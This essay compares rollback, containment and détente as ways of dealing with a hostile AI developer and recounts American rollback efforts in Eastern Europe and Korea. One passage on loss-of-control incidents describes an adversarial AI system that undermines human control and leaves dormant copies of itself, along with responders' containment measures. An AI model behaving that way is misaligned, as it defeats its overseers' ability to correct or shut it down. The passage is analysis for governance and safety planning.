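# Rollback, containment and détente as models for dealing with a hostile AI developer

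## The three Cold War strategies and the AI question they are applied to

During the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union (late 1940s to 1991), American presidents had three broad ways of dealing with a communist government they considered hostile. They could try to overthrow it (rollback), keep it from expanding and wait for it to change (containment), or negotiate with it (détente). A government that now believes an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is hostile or dangerous has roughly the same options. It can forcibly dismantle the developer's work through sabotage, seizure or bombing, restrict the developer, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips, or bargain for limits that both sides keep. The same question arises when an AI system has escaped its developer's control, though it is unclear what bargaining would mean in that case.

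Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, brought a version of this choice to a wide audience. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The essay that announced their paper, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken the American AI companies and is close to a system that can keep improving itself. The essay argues that Washington might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Such a threat goes well beyond containment, but whether it counts as rollback depends on how rollback is defined.

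### What the three words mean

Rollback means forcing a hostile government out of power, or out of territory it controls, by war, covert action or support for rebels. Containment means stopping a rival from expanding, while leaving it in place and expecting it to weaken or change over time.

The Korean War supplies examples of both containment and rollback. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States and its allies at first pursued containment. They fought to push the invaders back across the 38th parallel, the line between the two countries, and meant to let the North Korean state survive. Their landing at Inchon in September went so well that they switched to rollback and crossed the parallel to overthrow the northern government. China then sent in a large army and drove them south again, and the United States returned to containment.

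The term "containment" comes from the diplomat George Kennan, who in 1947 called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". *TWE Remembers George Kennan and Long Telegram*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts this idea with both appeasement and rollback.

Détente means negotiated limits and regular dealings between rivals that remain rivals. The standard example is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which American and Soviet negotiators opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, and which led to a first agreement in May 1972 (Arms Control Association, *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*, 2019). Henry Kissinger, who ran the policy for President Nixon, practised what he called linkage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, he made progress on ending the Vietnam War "something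 of a condition" for the progress on trade or arms limits that Moscow wanted.

Containment and détente both leave the rival in place, and a government can pursue them together. Only détente requires the rival's consent. A state can unilaterally refuse to sell chips to a rival, but an arms limit requires both sides to agree and to have some way of checking each other's compliance.

### Removing a government and destroying a capability

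The word "rollback" covers two separable aims, removing a government and destroying something it has, such as an army or a weapons programme. An attack with only the second aim is a disarming strike.

States have sabotaged a rival's nuclear programme without overthrowing its government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible ways to govern AI, lists cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's work on an atomic bomb. The German case differs a little because the Allies were also fighting to destroy the regime. In Iran and North Korea, the sabotage left the government in office, where it could start to rebuild the programme.

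Iran in 2026 shows how far the two aims can diverge. The historian Ferguson (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the United States killed the country's supreme leader and devastated its military capabilities. A faction of the Revolutionary Guards still held power and closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats and a few drone attacks. Ferguson describes the regime as "decapitated and all but disarmed", yet it could still seriously harm its enemies.

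The AI debate is mostly about capabilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI projects behind them. When a podcast host raised regime change, Hendrycks replied "I'm not advocating for trying to topple China", according to a transcription in a critical forum post, *Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also addresses the technology in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which recommends that American policymakers rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching human-level AI.

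The closest precedents for dismantling a foreign AI project are probably strikes on weapons programmes. The history of coups and invasions is less directly relevant, but it still matters somewhat because a government under attack has to guess what the attacker wants, and it may not believe that the bombing of its data centres is aimed only at its AI project.

### What there would be to restrict or destroy

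Most proposals of either kind concentrate on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is physical and expensive, and few firms can make the best chips. Ferguson points out that nearly all of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan. He also quotes a May 2026 estimate by the AI company Anthropic that, with tighter American restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

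The proposals respond to fears about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, usually human-level performance across a wide range of tasks. Some writers expect whoever gets superintelligence first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter version of the idea, in which the holder gets its way across every lever of power and can keep doing so indefinitely.

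It is quite possible that no such advantage is available. Patell and Guest argue that the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory attack to below a disastrous level, which requires several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the winner-take-all assumption itself, citing 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor in which the most popular model changed nearly every month. These data are decent evidence about the market for AI products, but much weaker evidence about a system that could speed up its own development, which is the case that concerns those worried about a decisive advantage.

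Belief may matter as much as fact, though, in the choice between force and restriction. Patell and Guest argue that a state could attack because it thinks a rival is heading for such an advantage, even if the rival never gets there. Such an attack is preventive because the attacker expects the rival to become more dangerous later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. Writers on AI often blur the two. Ferguson, for example, calls a Chinese move to take control of the Taiwan Strait "preemptive", although much of the motive he describes is that waiting makes China's position riskier.

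### Four kinds of target

"A hostile AI developer" could be any of several things, and the options change a good deal from one to the next.

- A rival state's own project. The government pays for it, guards it and may have nuclear weapons. The Cold War comparison fits best here.
- A foreign company. It lies outside the attacker's law, and its home government may or may not defend it. Rivals may also see a closer tie between company and state than there is. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts read AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind achieved superhuman play at the board game Go: they treated a private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power.
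- A company under the government's own law. Here a state can use courts, regulators and police, and it needs no war to shut a laboratory down. It does need the will. Ferguson describes an American order of June 2, 2026 that merely asked some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.
- An AI system that nobody controls. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, takes over the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

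Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases of lost control into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, the system works to undermine human control. An accidental case might involve many AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, without any agent opposing anyone. Only the adversarial case looks much like a hostile government, and even then the resemblance is weak, because the system has no territory or population, and perhaps nobody who could sign a treaty.

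How far rollback's two aims can be separated also depends on the target. A state can lose its AI project and remain a state. A company that exists to build AI may not survive the loss of its data centres and models, so dismantling its project comes close to abolishing the company. An uncontrolled AI system is both the capability and the adversary, so the two aims cannot be separated.

The target of a strategy can also change. Patell and Guest note that the American government already buys AI from private developers for military use and may become more closely tied to them. A firm that a rival regards as a foreign company one year could be part of a state project the next.

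### Other uses of "containment" and "rollback"

AI writers use "containment" in several senses, and only Kennan's is a policy toward a rival. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the word much more broadly in *Containment for AI* (2024). He wants regulation, technical safety work, new forms of ownership and international treaties that together keep a spreading technology under society's control. He says this is not containment in Kennan's geopolitical sense, and that the balance he seeks is "between humans and their tools". He also distinguishes it from the engineers' sense, which is isolating a computer system so that it cannot affect anything outside.

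Gruetzemacher takes the term "containment" from emergency response and uses it to mean halting an incident that is already under way. Responders would cut the AI system off from what it runs on, which in the worst cases could mean shutting down power grids. Before relaxing the emergency measures, they would also have to eliminate the danger, a step called threat neutralization, because an adversarial system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. This approach doesn't involve the patient waiting of Kennan's containment, and its final step is, if anything, closer to rollback.

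A reader commenting on the online essay *Contain and Verify* uses "mutual containment" to mean a treaty under which the United States and China would both limit their AI development and verify each other's compliance. Under the Cold War definitions, such a treaty is a form of détente.

"Rollback" is less confusing. In software it means restoring an earlier version, as when a company replaces a faulty model update with the previous version. Gruetzemacher also uses "rolling back containment" to mean lifting it.

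### Why the question became a live one

The argument over *Superintelligence Strategy* began in March 2025, when sabotage of a superintelligence project was still largely hypothetical. It became a more practical political question in 2026, when Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Ferguson estimated that the United States would have such a model at least six months before China, and compared this lead to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

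Diplomacy also picked up. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, CNAS reports, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On November 20, the day after the two met in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese reactions, notes that China's record of the meeting gave little more detail. On November 16, an article in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

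### Who defends which strategy

Few writers on AI set out all three strategies and choose among them, and most defend only one. Hendrycks and his co-authors come fairly close to covering all three. They compare their plan to Cold War deterrence, nonproliferation and containment, and they hope it will end in détente, but they do not propose full rollback.

Bargaining has the most defenders. Ferguson wants a détente built on AI arms control. He argues that China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind, whereas the Soviets put off arms limits until they had caught up. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint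 and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

A reader who wants to compare all three strategies therefore has to draw on authors who mostly addressed narrower questions, and some of their proposals fit more than one strategy. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling to win a mutual agreement on the pace of AI development. This proposal uses a tool of containment to pursue the goal of détente. CNAS does not use the Cold War labels, but its list of recommendations includes keeping American technology out of China's AI programme, opening diplomatic channels with Beijing, and rehearsing an intervention.

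## Rollback in Eastern Europe: planned, tried and given up, 1948–1956

American attempts at rollback began in Eastern Europe. The Soviet army had occupied most of the region while defeating Germany, and by 1948 communist governments loyal to Moscow ruled Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Albania. Another took over the Soviet zone of Germany in 1949. From 1948 to 1956, American officials drew up plans to detach these "satellites", as they called them, from the Soviet Union and sent in agents and weapons, but they did not intervene when East Germans rebelled in 1953 and Hungarians in 1956.

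### What the early directives allowed

The Truman administration authorized methods for rollback before it adopted rollback as a goal. In June 1948 the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee on foreign and military policy, approved directive NSC 10/2, which told the CIA to conduct covert operations. Planners had to arrange these operations so that, if anyone found out, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* quotes the list of permitted activities, which included propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, demolition, and help for underground resistance movements and guerrillas. The directive did not cover combat by regular military forces.

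A new branch of the CIA, the Office of Policy Coordination (OPC), started this work in September. It took its peacetime guidance from the State Department, and the CIA's own director had little control over it, according to a CIA history (1994). George Kennan, who had given containment its name, was closely involved and wrote six of the thirty documents in the State Department's *Psychological and Political Warfare*, a collection on the directive and its origins. The Senate's Church Committee later found that the OPC had grown from 302 staff in 1949 to 2,812 in 1952, plus more than 3,000 contract personnel overseas.

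In November 1948, NSC 20/4 (National Security Council, 1948) called for "the gradual retraction of undue Russian power and influence" from the countries around Russia's traditional borders, by methods short of war. It listed separate aims in case war came, including an end to Soviet domination everywhere outside Russia.

The Council probably stopped short of war because the Soviet army, according to intelligence estimates in the same paper, could overrun continental Europe in about six months. NSC 20/4 confined peacetime rollback to methods short of war nine months before the first Soviet atomic test, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That timing weakens the argument in Hungarian Review's *Liberation Cancelled!* that the Soviet bomb sealed Eastern Europe's fate.

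After that test in August 1949, American planners became more ambitious and more alarmed. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a 1950 review, called for a rapid military build-up "to check and to roll back the Kremlin's drive for world domination". It also recommended covert operations aimed at "fomenting and supporting unrest and revolt in selected strategic satellite countries", but rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Truman signed *NSC 68* in September 1950, after the outbreak of the Korean War had settled the argument in favour of spending more. According to the introduction to one edition of the document, military spending went from a request of under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951.

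None of these papers explained how a revolt the United States had helped to start would survive the arrival of Soviet tanks. NSC 68 expressed the hope that Moscow, facing a much stronger West, would see it as in its interest to relax its pressure and then gradually withdraw.

### The case for liberation

Republican critics saw little of this secret planning, and they accused Truman of merely holding the line. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist and professor of philosophy who also consulted for the OPC, made the most thorough argument in his 1953 book *Containment or Liberation?* John Foster Dulles, the lawyer who became Eisenhower's secretary of state in 1953, had made a more popular version of the case in "A Policy of Boldness", a *Life* magazine article of May 1952.

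They argued, roughly, that the Soviet Union had conquered a large region but had not yet absorbed it. The people were hostile and the economies were only partly tied to the Soviet one, and containment gave Moscow time to finish absorbing them. NSC 68 put the satellites' population at about 75 million and their annual output at $21 billion, against $65 billion for the Soviet Union itself. Burnham concluded that the West would eventually lose even if the Soviet Union did no more than keep what it had.

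A purely defensive policy also loses ground over time against an opponent that attacks in many places, because some defenses will fail and the defender never tries to recover what it has lost. Dulles compared Truman's policies to a treadmill, on which the country might at best stay in the same place until it dropped from exhaustion. Burnham doubted that anyone would go on making sacrifices for a stalemate. He also thought the West's best potential allies were the people already under communist rule, who would stop resisting if they concluded nobody would ever help them.

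Critics also objected to containment on moral grounds. The Republican platform of 1952 called it "negative, futile and immoral" for abandoning countless people to despotism. Critics took containment to mean tacit acceptance of Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, according to *Behind the Curtain* (2000), the Washington Examiner's review of Peter Grose's history of the covert campaign. The charge had some force, because at Yalta in 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had promised free elections to the countries liberated from Germany, and most of these countries never got them.

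Dulles wanted the United States to declare publicly that it expected liberation, and to back the declaration with broadcasts, support for refugees and encouragement of passive resistance. He did not call for war or even uprisings. He thought these measures would make it so hard for Moscow to hold its empire that it could not expand it, and that some satellites might break away peacefully. His model was Yugoslavia, whose communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow in 1948.

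The forecast that the adversary would grow stronger was about half right. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew quickly, which made every later attempt at liberation more dangerous. But in 1953 the Council still considered the satellites' armies relatively unreliable and their governments dependent on Soviet troops, so Moscow had absorbed them less fully than Burnham feared. The weakest part of Dulles's plan was its reliance on people to hope for liberation without taking up arms for it, because Washington could encourage that hope but could not control how people acted on it.

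### Albania, and how much Philby explains

By the time of the 1952 campaign, the OPC and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had been trying rollback for several years. They started with Albania, which looked like the easiest target because it was small and poor and, after Tito's break with Moscow, had no land border with any Soviet ally.

The British trained Albanian exiles on Malta and landed a first party of nine by boat in October 1949. About half were soon dead or missing, and the others escaped to Greece. The CIA began parachuting in its own recruits in November 1950. Of twelve men dropped in July 1951, ten died. The Albanian security police captured the other two and put them on public trial that autumn. The police forced a captured radio operator to send messages they dictated, and his controllers responded by sending more men. After another trial in Tirana in April 1954,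 the campaign was effectively over. Nobody has a firm count of the dead. The usual figure is at least 300, but it seems to include Albanians who had sheltered the agents or merely had family ties to them.

The best-known explanation for the Albanian operation's failure is that Kim Philby, a senior SIS officer who spied for Moscow, betrayed it. He arrived in Washington in October 1949 as the SIS's liaison with the CIA and helped to coordinate the operation until the summer of 1951, when he was recalled because two associates, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, had defected. Nicholas Bethell's *The Great Betrayal* (1984) gave him the central role in its account. Philby certainly knew the broad plans, and he had strong reason to pass them on.

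Other evidence points to ordinary bad security. Albert Lulushi, who drew on declassified CIA files for *Operation Valuable Fiend* (2014), gives much more weight to infiltration. Recruiters found their men in exile communities and refugee camps in Italy and Greece, where Albanian informers listened to the gossip of rival factions. Philby may not have known exactly where many of the American drops would land. The losses also continued for more than two years after he left Washington, and in that period the false radio messages caused much of the damage.

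Philby probably made a bad operation worse, particularly in its first two years. It would likely have failed even without him, because similar operations elsewhere failed in much the same way.

### Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine

The Polish case was the most embarrassing. Freedom and Independence (WiN, from its Polish initials) was a real underground organisation that grew out of the wartime resistance. The communist security police had largely destroyed it by the end of 1947. They then set up a false leadership, which contacted WiN's representatives abroad and claimed to have many thousands of supporters ready to fight.

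The CIA and the SIS believed the story. The CIA parachuted in money, weapons, radios and some agents, and all of these went to the police. At the end of December 1952, three weeks before Eisenhower took office, Polish radio exposed the scheme. Most accounts put the money lost at a million dollars or more. The number of couriers and genuine resisters the police caught this way is harder to establish.

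Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and western Ukraine, which the Soviet Union had annexed, had real partisan movements, with tens of thousands of fighters in the mid-1940s. By 1949, when the CIA dropped its first two couriers into Ukraine, Soviet forces had already broken most of the resistance by killing fighters and deporting the families who fed them. Soviet troops killed the Ukrainian commander, Roman Shukhevych, in March 1950. The CIA parachuted the Lithuanian partisan leader Juozas Lukša home that October, and he was killed less than a year later.

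The SIS sent several dozen agents to the Baltic coast in fast boats crewed by former German sailors. Soviet security officers had set up false partisan bands to receive them, and kept up the deception until the mid-1950s. Nearly all the agents ended up dead, in prison or working under Soviet control. A CIA historian later called the agency's Ukrainian effort "ill-fated and tragic".

These deceptions worked partly because Western officers could not check what they heard. There were few travellers, no free press, and hardly any diplomats who could move about unwatched. Reports of a thriving underground came only from the underground itself, so police who had captured one radio and its codes could send as many false reports as they wanted.

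### The East German revolt of June 1953

Stalin died in March 1953, and on June 16 building workers in East Berlin went on strike against higher work quotas. By the next day the protests had spread to several hundred towns, and people were demanding free elections. Coleman (2000), in *Eisenhower and the Berlin Problem, 1953–1954*, calls the uprising "a widespread popular rebellion". Soviet troops and tanks put it down, mostly within a day, and at least 55 people died.

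The revolt surprised Washington. The American radio station in West Berlin had helped spread news of the strike, though its supervisors refused to broadcast the strikers' call for a general strike. When the National Security Council met on June 18, Eisenhower's advisers raised the possibility of sending weapons. Eisenhower thought this would only get people slaughtered, and that the time to act would come if revolts became far more serious and widespread, in China as well as Europe.

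The Council then adopted NSC 158, a paper on exploiting the unrest (listed among the Wilson Center's documents from that month). It approved encouraging resistance short of mass rebellion in areas that Soviet troops controlled. The most visible measure was food aid, and East Germans collected more than five million parcels in West Berlin over the summer and autumn.

James Conant, the American high commissioner in Germany, said the aim was to "keep the pot simmering but not to bring it to a boil". *Almost Successful Recipe*, a draft history from the Defense Department, applies his remark to American policy across Eastern Europe. According to the history, Washington wanted enough disaffection to loosen the satellites' ties to Moscow, but not enough to provoke brutal reprisals. It is hard to see how anyone could have controlled disaffection so precisely from outside.

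### Project Solarium

The revolt broke out while three teams of officers and officials were secretly reviewing strategy for Eisenhower in Project Solarium. They met in the basement of the National War College in Washington (Hudson, *Solarium at 70*). Each team had orders to make the best case for one policy. Lay's 1953 *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* contains summaries of all three cases.

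- Task Force A, under Kennan, defended a more confident containment. It expected Soviet power to decline if the West stayed strong for ten years or more, at a cost of about $40 billion a year. It also wanted Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe, beginning with a negotiated reunification of Germany. It called this a "roll back", although nobody would have forced the Soviets to leave.
- Task Force B, under Major General James McCormack, proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc. The United States would announce that any military advance across it meant general war, that is, an all-out war with the Soviet Union. This would in theory spare the country any more limited wars like Korea.
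- Task Force C, under Vice Admiral Richard Conolly, argued for rollback. Its members held that the Soviet Union would not fall apart by itself but "must and can be shaken apart".

Task Force C believed that time was working against the United States, because within about five years the Soviet Union would be able to deal it a destructive blow. It proposed that in those five years the United States attack communist organisations around the world, greatly expand its covert operations, blockade China with Nationalist help, and press for a Soviet withdrawal from East Germany and Austria. An "all-out political offensive to overthrow satellite governments" would come between 1958 and 1965. Overthrowing the communist government in China was a more distant goal.

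The plan would cost about $60 billion in the first fiscal years, falling below $45 billion by 1958. The team admitted its plan carried a greater risk of general war. It also expected the allies to object, so it proposed to reveal the full plan to them only gradually, as successes occurred.

Even this team did not want early revolts. For the first five years it meant to keep up hopes of independence in the satellites "without inciting them to premature or suicidal insurrection". It seems to have misread the failures so far, blaming the poor results of covert action on the lack of a national strategy and a central command post. Only half a year earlier, Polish radio had revealed that the police had invented the resistance movement WiN, and a command post in Washington would not obviously have helped against that deception.

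Task Forces A and C disagreed largely about whether Soviet power would decline or grow over time. A dangerous push to speed up its decline made little sense if it was going to decline anyway, but waiting was the more dangerous choice if it was going to grow. Task Force A saw signs of change in Moscow since Stalin's death. It also asked what would replace the Soviet government after a victorious war, since it could find no group in Russia capable of forming a democratic one.

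Eisenhower heard the presentations on July 16, 1953. According to a note attached to the National Security Council's minutes, he remarked that "the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one". He asked what the United States would do with Russia after winning, given how reluctant Americans had been to occupy conquered territory. He worried that demanding more of a free people than they wanted to give would require more and more controls, until the country became a garrison state. He also pointed out that America's forward bases were on allied soil, so the allies had to be persuaded.

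Eisenhower wanted the teams to merge their best ideas into one policy. They refused, and told his assistant Robert Cutler that Teams A and C disagreed too fundamentally about what the Russians intended. Cutler wrote that Eisenhower "seemed very put out". The job went to the Council's staff.

### How rollback lost

The result was NSC 162/2, which Eisenhower approved on October 30, 1953. In it, the National Security Council (1953) concluded that detaching any major European satellite from the Soviet bloc did "not now appear feasible except by Soviet acquiescence or by war".

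The revolt in East Germany had shown that the Soviets had failed to subdue the satellite populations, but it had not much reduced the Soviets' ability to control them. The Council expected that ability to last as long as enough Soviet troops stayed in the region. Detaching a satellite would also achieve less than Burnham had supposed. It would hurt Soviet prestige and somewhat weaken Soviet conventional forces in Europe, but it would not decisively affect the Soviet Union's ability to fight or to deliver nuclear weapons.

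The risk was also rising. The Council did not expect Moscow to start a general war deliberately, but it judged that fear of one would not deter the Soviets from countering Western moves they saw as a serious threat to their security. It also judged that their growing arsenal might make them react more sharply to provocation. A local clash could then become a general war that neither side wanted. The United States also could not defend itself without its allies, who would accept the dangers of hosting American bases only if they believed the strategy was for mutual defence.

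Part of rollback survived as policy. In December 1953 the Council's staff drafted another paper, NSC 174, which recommended resisting Soviet domination of the satellites through pressure and propaganda, according to the Wilson Center. But Eisenhower had given up using American forces. The National Security Archive's *Eisenhower Concluded Neither U.S. Military Operations Nor Popular Uprisings Were Feasible* (2017) dates that decision to early in his presidency and attributes it to fear of war with the Soviet Union. In public, his administration kept talking about liberation.

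Historians still argue about what to call the policy. Borhi, in *Az Egyesült Államok Kelet-Európa-politikájának néhány kérdése, 1948-1956*, describes the removal of Soviet influence from Eastern Europe as one of Washington's real priorities after 1947. His longer 1999 article, the main scholarly account in English, is titled "Rollback, Liberation, Containment, or Inaction?" The right label depends on the actor, since the OPC was attempting rollback, the diplomats mostly practised containment, and the president chose inaction when a crisis came.

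### Hungary, 1956

On October 23, 1956, students in Budapest marched for reform, and that night the secret police shot at the crowds. Soviet tanks entered the city and met armed resistance. Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, became prime minister and arranged a ceasefire, and for a few days it looked as if the rebels had won. On November 1 Nagy declared Hungary neutral and announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. On November 4 the Soviet army attacked in force. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting, and some 200,000 fled the country.

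Washington knew very little about what was happening in Hungary. The CIA had a single Hungarian-speaking officer in Budapest, who spent most of his time on his cover job at the American legation. The OPC's years of work had produced no network there that could report on the revolt, let alone direct it.

Several options came up during the crisis:

- *Sending troops.* Eisenhower never seriously considered this. Hungary had no coast and no border with a NATO member, and neighbouring Austria had become neutral in 1955. He later wrote that Hungary was as inaccessible to the United States as Tibet.
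- *Dropping weapons.* Some CIA officers wanted to fly in arms, and Eisenhower refused.
- *Going to the United Nations.* The United States did this, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution in the Security Council. The General Assembly then demanded a Soviet withdrawal, without effect.
- *Reassuring Moscow.* Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not turn a free Hungary against them.

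Eisenhower's main worry, which he raised at a Council meeting on October 26, was that Soviet leaders who saw their empire slipping away might take extreme measures, even start a world war. He therefore took up the idea of reassuring them. In a speech in Dallas the next day, Dulles said of the satellites: "We do not look upon these nations as potential military allies." The American ambassador in Moscow, Charles Bohlen, drew the Soviet leaders' attention to that passage, as he had been instructed to do.

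The American message probably did not prompt the invasion, although critics have since called it a green light. Notes of the Soviet leaders' meetings, which became public in the 1990s, show that on October 30, when they already had the message, the leaders were prepared to negotiate a withdrawal of their troops. They reversed themselves the next day. Khrushchev argued that leaving Hungary would look like weakness to the West, which he thought was already winning in Egypt, where Britain and France had just intervened over the Suez Canal. The message may still have confirmed that an invasion would be safe.

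The other controversy concerns Radio Free Europe, a station in Munich that broadcast to Eastern Europe in local languages with secret CIA funding. Its Hungarian staff were exiles, and their American supervisors checked few scripts before broadcast. Some programmes attacked Nagy as a tool of Moscow while he was moving towards the rebels. Others gave advice on fighting tanks and organising resistance. On November 4, during the Soviet attack, a press review relayed a British newspaper's prediction that if the Hungarians held out for three or four days, pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible.

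William Griffith, the station's political adviser, examined 308 of the programmes a few weeks later. He found 16 that distorted or badly mishandled official policy, and no direct promise that American troops would come. His findings are a fair defence against the charge that the station deliberately incited the revolt, which had domestic causes in any case. They are a weaker defence against the charge that it led people to expect help, because listeners did not hear a representative sample of the programmes. Listeners heard some encouragement after four years in which American leaders had spoken of liberation, and many refugees said afterwards that they had counted on Western help.

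### What was particular to Eastern Europe

These failures had at least three causes, and Albania and Hungary help to separate the first two.

In Hungary, the obstacle to rollback was the government's protector, a stronger state willing to fight to keep it in power. The secret police had collapsed within a week and part of the Hungarian army had joined the rebels, so in the narrow sense the overthrow had succeeded before Soviet troops reversed it. The Soviet army alone might have been enough to keep the United States out, as it had been in the planning of 1948. But by 1956 the Soviet Union also had hydrogen bombs, so American intervention would have risked nuclear attacks on cities in Western Europe and possibly the United States.

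Albania had no Soviet army on its borders, so Soviet intervention would have been difficult, and the operation never got far enough to provoke any. The obstacle was a closed police state that watched its people, had informers among the exiles and could turn captured agents against their controllers. Outsiders could not build a resistance movement under those conditions or reliably find out whether one existed. A quarrel inside the Communist Party and a popular revolt did break down the Hungarian police state, but Western agents played no significant part in them.

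Moscow did give up one position in these years. Task Force C had listed a Soviet withdrawal from Austria and an Austrian treaty among its goals for the first five years. Both happened in 1955, when the four occupying powers signed a treaty and Soviet troops left in return for Austrian neutrality. This was the "Soviet acquiescence" that NSC 162/2 had named as the alternative to war. Austria is an imperfect comparison, though, because it already had an elected, non-communist government and Moscow had less to lose there.

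The third cause was the gap between what American leaders promised in public and what they had decided in private. It may well have raised the death toll by persuading some Hungarians to fight on, but it did not make rollback fail, since the Soviet army would have crushed them anyway. The Council had judged in a 1953 paper that no major satellite could leave without Soviet consent or a war, and it restricted that paper to officials with an "absolute need-to-know". The Hungarians who waited for American help in November 1956 had only the speeches and broadcasts to go by.

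## Rollback outside Europe and how often overthrow succeeded

In the autumn of 1950, the United States sent its own army to overthrow the communist government of North Korea, something it never did in Eastern Europe. Korea is still the main case of rollback by open war.

### Korea: from restoring a border to destroying a state

President Truman began with a narrow aim in Korea. In June 1950 the United Nations (UN) Security Council called on North Korea to withdraw to the 38th parallel and asked UN members to help the South repel the attack. But in July, while the UN forces were still retreating, their American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, told two visiting chiefs of staff, "I intend to destroy and not to drive back the North Korean forces." The remark comes from the US Army's official history, reproduced in Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*.

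Truman's closest advisers did not think that winning required crossing the parallel, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought it unrealistic to rule out a crossing. The compromise was NSC 81/1, a National Security Council paper that Truman approved on September 11. The draft, Lay's *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea* (1950), contains the staff's reasoning. The staff favoured uniting Korea if this carried no substantial risk of general war, but thought the risk would be low only if Moscow and Beijing both stood aside, which they called "possible, but not probable".

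The staff nonetheless recommended letting MacArthur go north "in pursuance of a roll-back" to destroy the North Korean army, but only if no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered North Korea and neither government had announced that it would enter or threatened to resist. Occupying the country would need Truman's explicit approval.

Four days after Truman approved the paper, MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines. By the end of September he had recaptured Seoul and routed the invaders. On September 27 the Joint Chiefs sent him a directive that repeated the conditions. Two days later George Marshall, the new secretary of defense, told him to "feel unhampered tactically and strategically" about going north. South Korean troops crossed into the North on October 1. On October 7 the UN General Assembly, where the Soviet Union had no veto, recommended "all appropriate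 steps" to ensure stability throughout Korea. MacArthur read this as permission to conquer the North.

China had already objected on September 30, when its premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, said publicly that the Chinese would not tolerate an invasion of their neighbour. Because Washington had no relations with Beijing, he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, on October 3 to pass on a warning. Webb (1950), the acting secretary of state, told American embassies two days later that China had threatened to send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did.

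American officials had several reasons for discounting the warning, according to Korean War Online's *The Invasion of North Korea*:

- China had made threats before and had not acted on them. Officials also assumed that a government really planning to attack would keep quiet about it.
- They distrusted Panikkar, whom they considered sympathetic to the communists. Only days earlier he had reported that China did not intend to enter the war.
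- A UN committee was about to vote on the resolution, and Truman suspected an attempt to blackmail the UN.
- The military evidence was mixed. MacArthur's intelligence chief believed that between 9 and 18 Chinese divisions were massing at the border crossings. His staff still filed the threat under "diplomatic blackmail".

These reasons were all defensible. On October 3, the day Zhou saw Panikkar, even perfect intelligence would have shown that Chinese leaders were still undecided. In a message that reached Stalin that day, Mao wrote that he had planned to send several divisions but now feared "extremely serious consequences" (Wilson Center (1950)).

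The weaker part of the American decision was that Washington did not keep to its own conditions. The September directive had treated a threat to resist as a reason not to cross the 38th parallel, and Zhou's message was plainly such a threat. But on October 9 the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to keep fighting if major Chinese units appeared anywhere in Korea, as long as he saw a reasonable chance of success.

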